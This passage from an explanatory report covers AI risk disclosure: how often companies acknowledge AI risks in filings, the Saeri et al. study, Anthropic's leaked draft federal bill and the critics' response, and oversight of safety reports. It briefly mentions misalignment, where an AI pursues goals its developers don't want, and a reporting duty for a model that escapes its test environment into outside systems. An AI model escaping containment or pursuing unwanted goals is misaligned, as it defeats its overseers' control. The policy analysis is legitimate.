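Of the 1,901 publicly recorded incidents that could be compared, 1,049 involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before. The company disclosed it afterwards in only 99 of these cases (9%). The test was also generous, because a general sentence about the company's AI often counted as disclosure.

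Research on cybersecurity found that companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks used to be more likely to suffer breaches later, so the disclosures were useful to investors. This link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose such risks whether or not they were especially exposed. The same could happen with AI risk disclosures. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, and a warning that most companies give does little to help investors identify the riskier ones.

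Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked beyond securities filings in *Unmitigated?*, searching 539 annual reports, policies and other documents for any acknowledgement of the same 24 risks. Their sample was the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. The researchers estimate that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged none, with a margin of about eight percentage points either way.

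The companies that build general-purpose AI mostly acknowledged the more familiar risks. While 85% mentioned discrimination, only 15% mentioned misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users don't want. Yet the 272 experts in a companion survey had assigned such developers some of the greatest responsibility for dealing with AI risks. As with the scores for the White House pledges, companies may be addressing risks they don't mention. The researchers gathered most of the documents in January and February 2026, before the summer's hacking incidents, so companies may say more now.

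The study also provides rare data on how often companies answer private requests. In June the researchers emailed companies to invite corrections and missing documents, and 16 of the 173 that received the message (9%) responded. The Foundation Model Transparency Index got responses from 14 of 19 developers in 2024, but it was going to publish their scores by name.

OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from this study too, because their shares were not publicly traded. A developer that lists its shares has to tell investors about risks to its business, which could reveal security breaches, lawsuits or dependence on a few suppliers. These studies give less reason to expect new information about dangers that mainly affect other people.

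Compulsory reporting can still change behaviour, as it did when mine owners had to put their safety records in financial filings. Saeri and colleagues cite a study in which British companies that had to start reporting their greenhouse gas emissions cut them by about 8% relative to comparable European companies. But emissions, like mine injuries, can be counted in the same way at every company.

### Anthropic's draft federal law

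Congress can override state disclosure laws. Anthropic supported SB 53 in September 2025 (The Decoder, *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). In June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers.

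The draft would have overridden state rules on public disclosure of risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That would have removed most of what SB 53 requires, as well as similar duties in New York and Illinois. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays Politico's report, says federal duties would have replaced these state duties. Developers would still have had to publish frameworks and release reports, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents, but to the US Commerce Department.

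Critics were angriest about a different part of the bill, which let the government block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. He and others said the draft was worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July.

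The draft's terms on disclosure were more mixed. thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, found them stronger than those in the FRONTIER Act, but quoted the New York politician Alex Bores, who said that parts of the bill, including its reporting deadlines, were weaker than existing state law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI gave Anthropic some credit for proposing "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill", but he worried that auditors would compete to be lenient, because developers would choose and pay them and the government wouldn't license them.

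Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied on 18 October. His statement, which thezvi quotes at length, made several points in the company's defence:

- The draft put into legal language ideas that Anthropic had published in June, and did not include everything the company wanted.
- A single federal standard makes sense for publishing test results and reporting incidents, while states would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability.
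- The threshold for catastrophe came directly from California law.
- The draft went further than earlier proposals by requiring developers to report when a model breaks out of its test environment and gets into outside systems.

The last point is significant, because it would have covered the Hugging Face attack much more clearly than SB 53 does.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Cimino also admitted the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". He said a new version would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He added that Anthropic would reconsider the threshold for catastrophe, look at stricter incident reporting and try to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator.

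Criticism almost certainly led Cimino to make this promise, since he made it two days after the leak and addressed the critics' complaints one by one. But he defended the part of the draft that takes away the states' power to require public disclosure or incident reports, and he did not offer to restore that power. Wiblin noticed that the promised revision also didn't appear to leave states the power to halt a model.

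Anthropic also faced pressure from the other side. The Russian-language article *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thought the draft protected the public too little, while David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it would burden start-ups. On 5 November, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, still described the bill as an early, private draft. On the scale used for earlier cases, the critics had obtained a statement. They got that only because somebody leaked the text, since SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish what they ask lawmakers to do.

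### Who checks the documents

SB 53 made OpenAI's framework enforceable by the state, but it was the Midas Project that publicly compared the framework with the safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex. This kind of work takes time and expertise, as Greenblatt said of his own complaint about Anthropic, and the law gives outsiders little help with it. They can't sue, and although they can report a critical incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the office is required to review developers' reports but not theirs.

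Outsiders can't do this work for the confidential reports. If a company tells the state about an alarming incident and then publishes a reassuring safety report, only officials can see the contradiction. They may pass the incident report to the legislature or the governor after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, but the law doesn't require them to tell the public.

The anonymised totals of critical incidents due from 2027 may help a little. If the state counts more incidents than companies have announced, reporters will know that at least one developer has an incident it hasn't made public. They will have to ask every developer, because the totals won't show which one it was.
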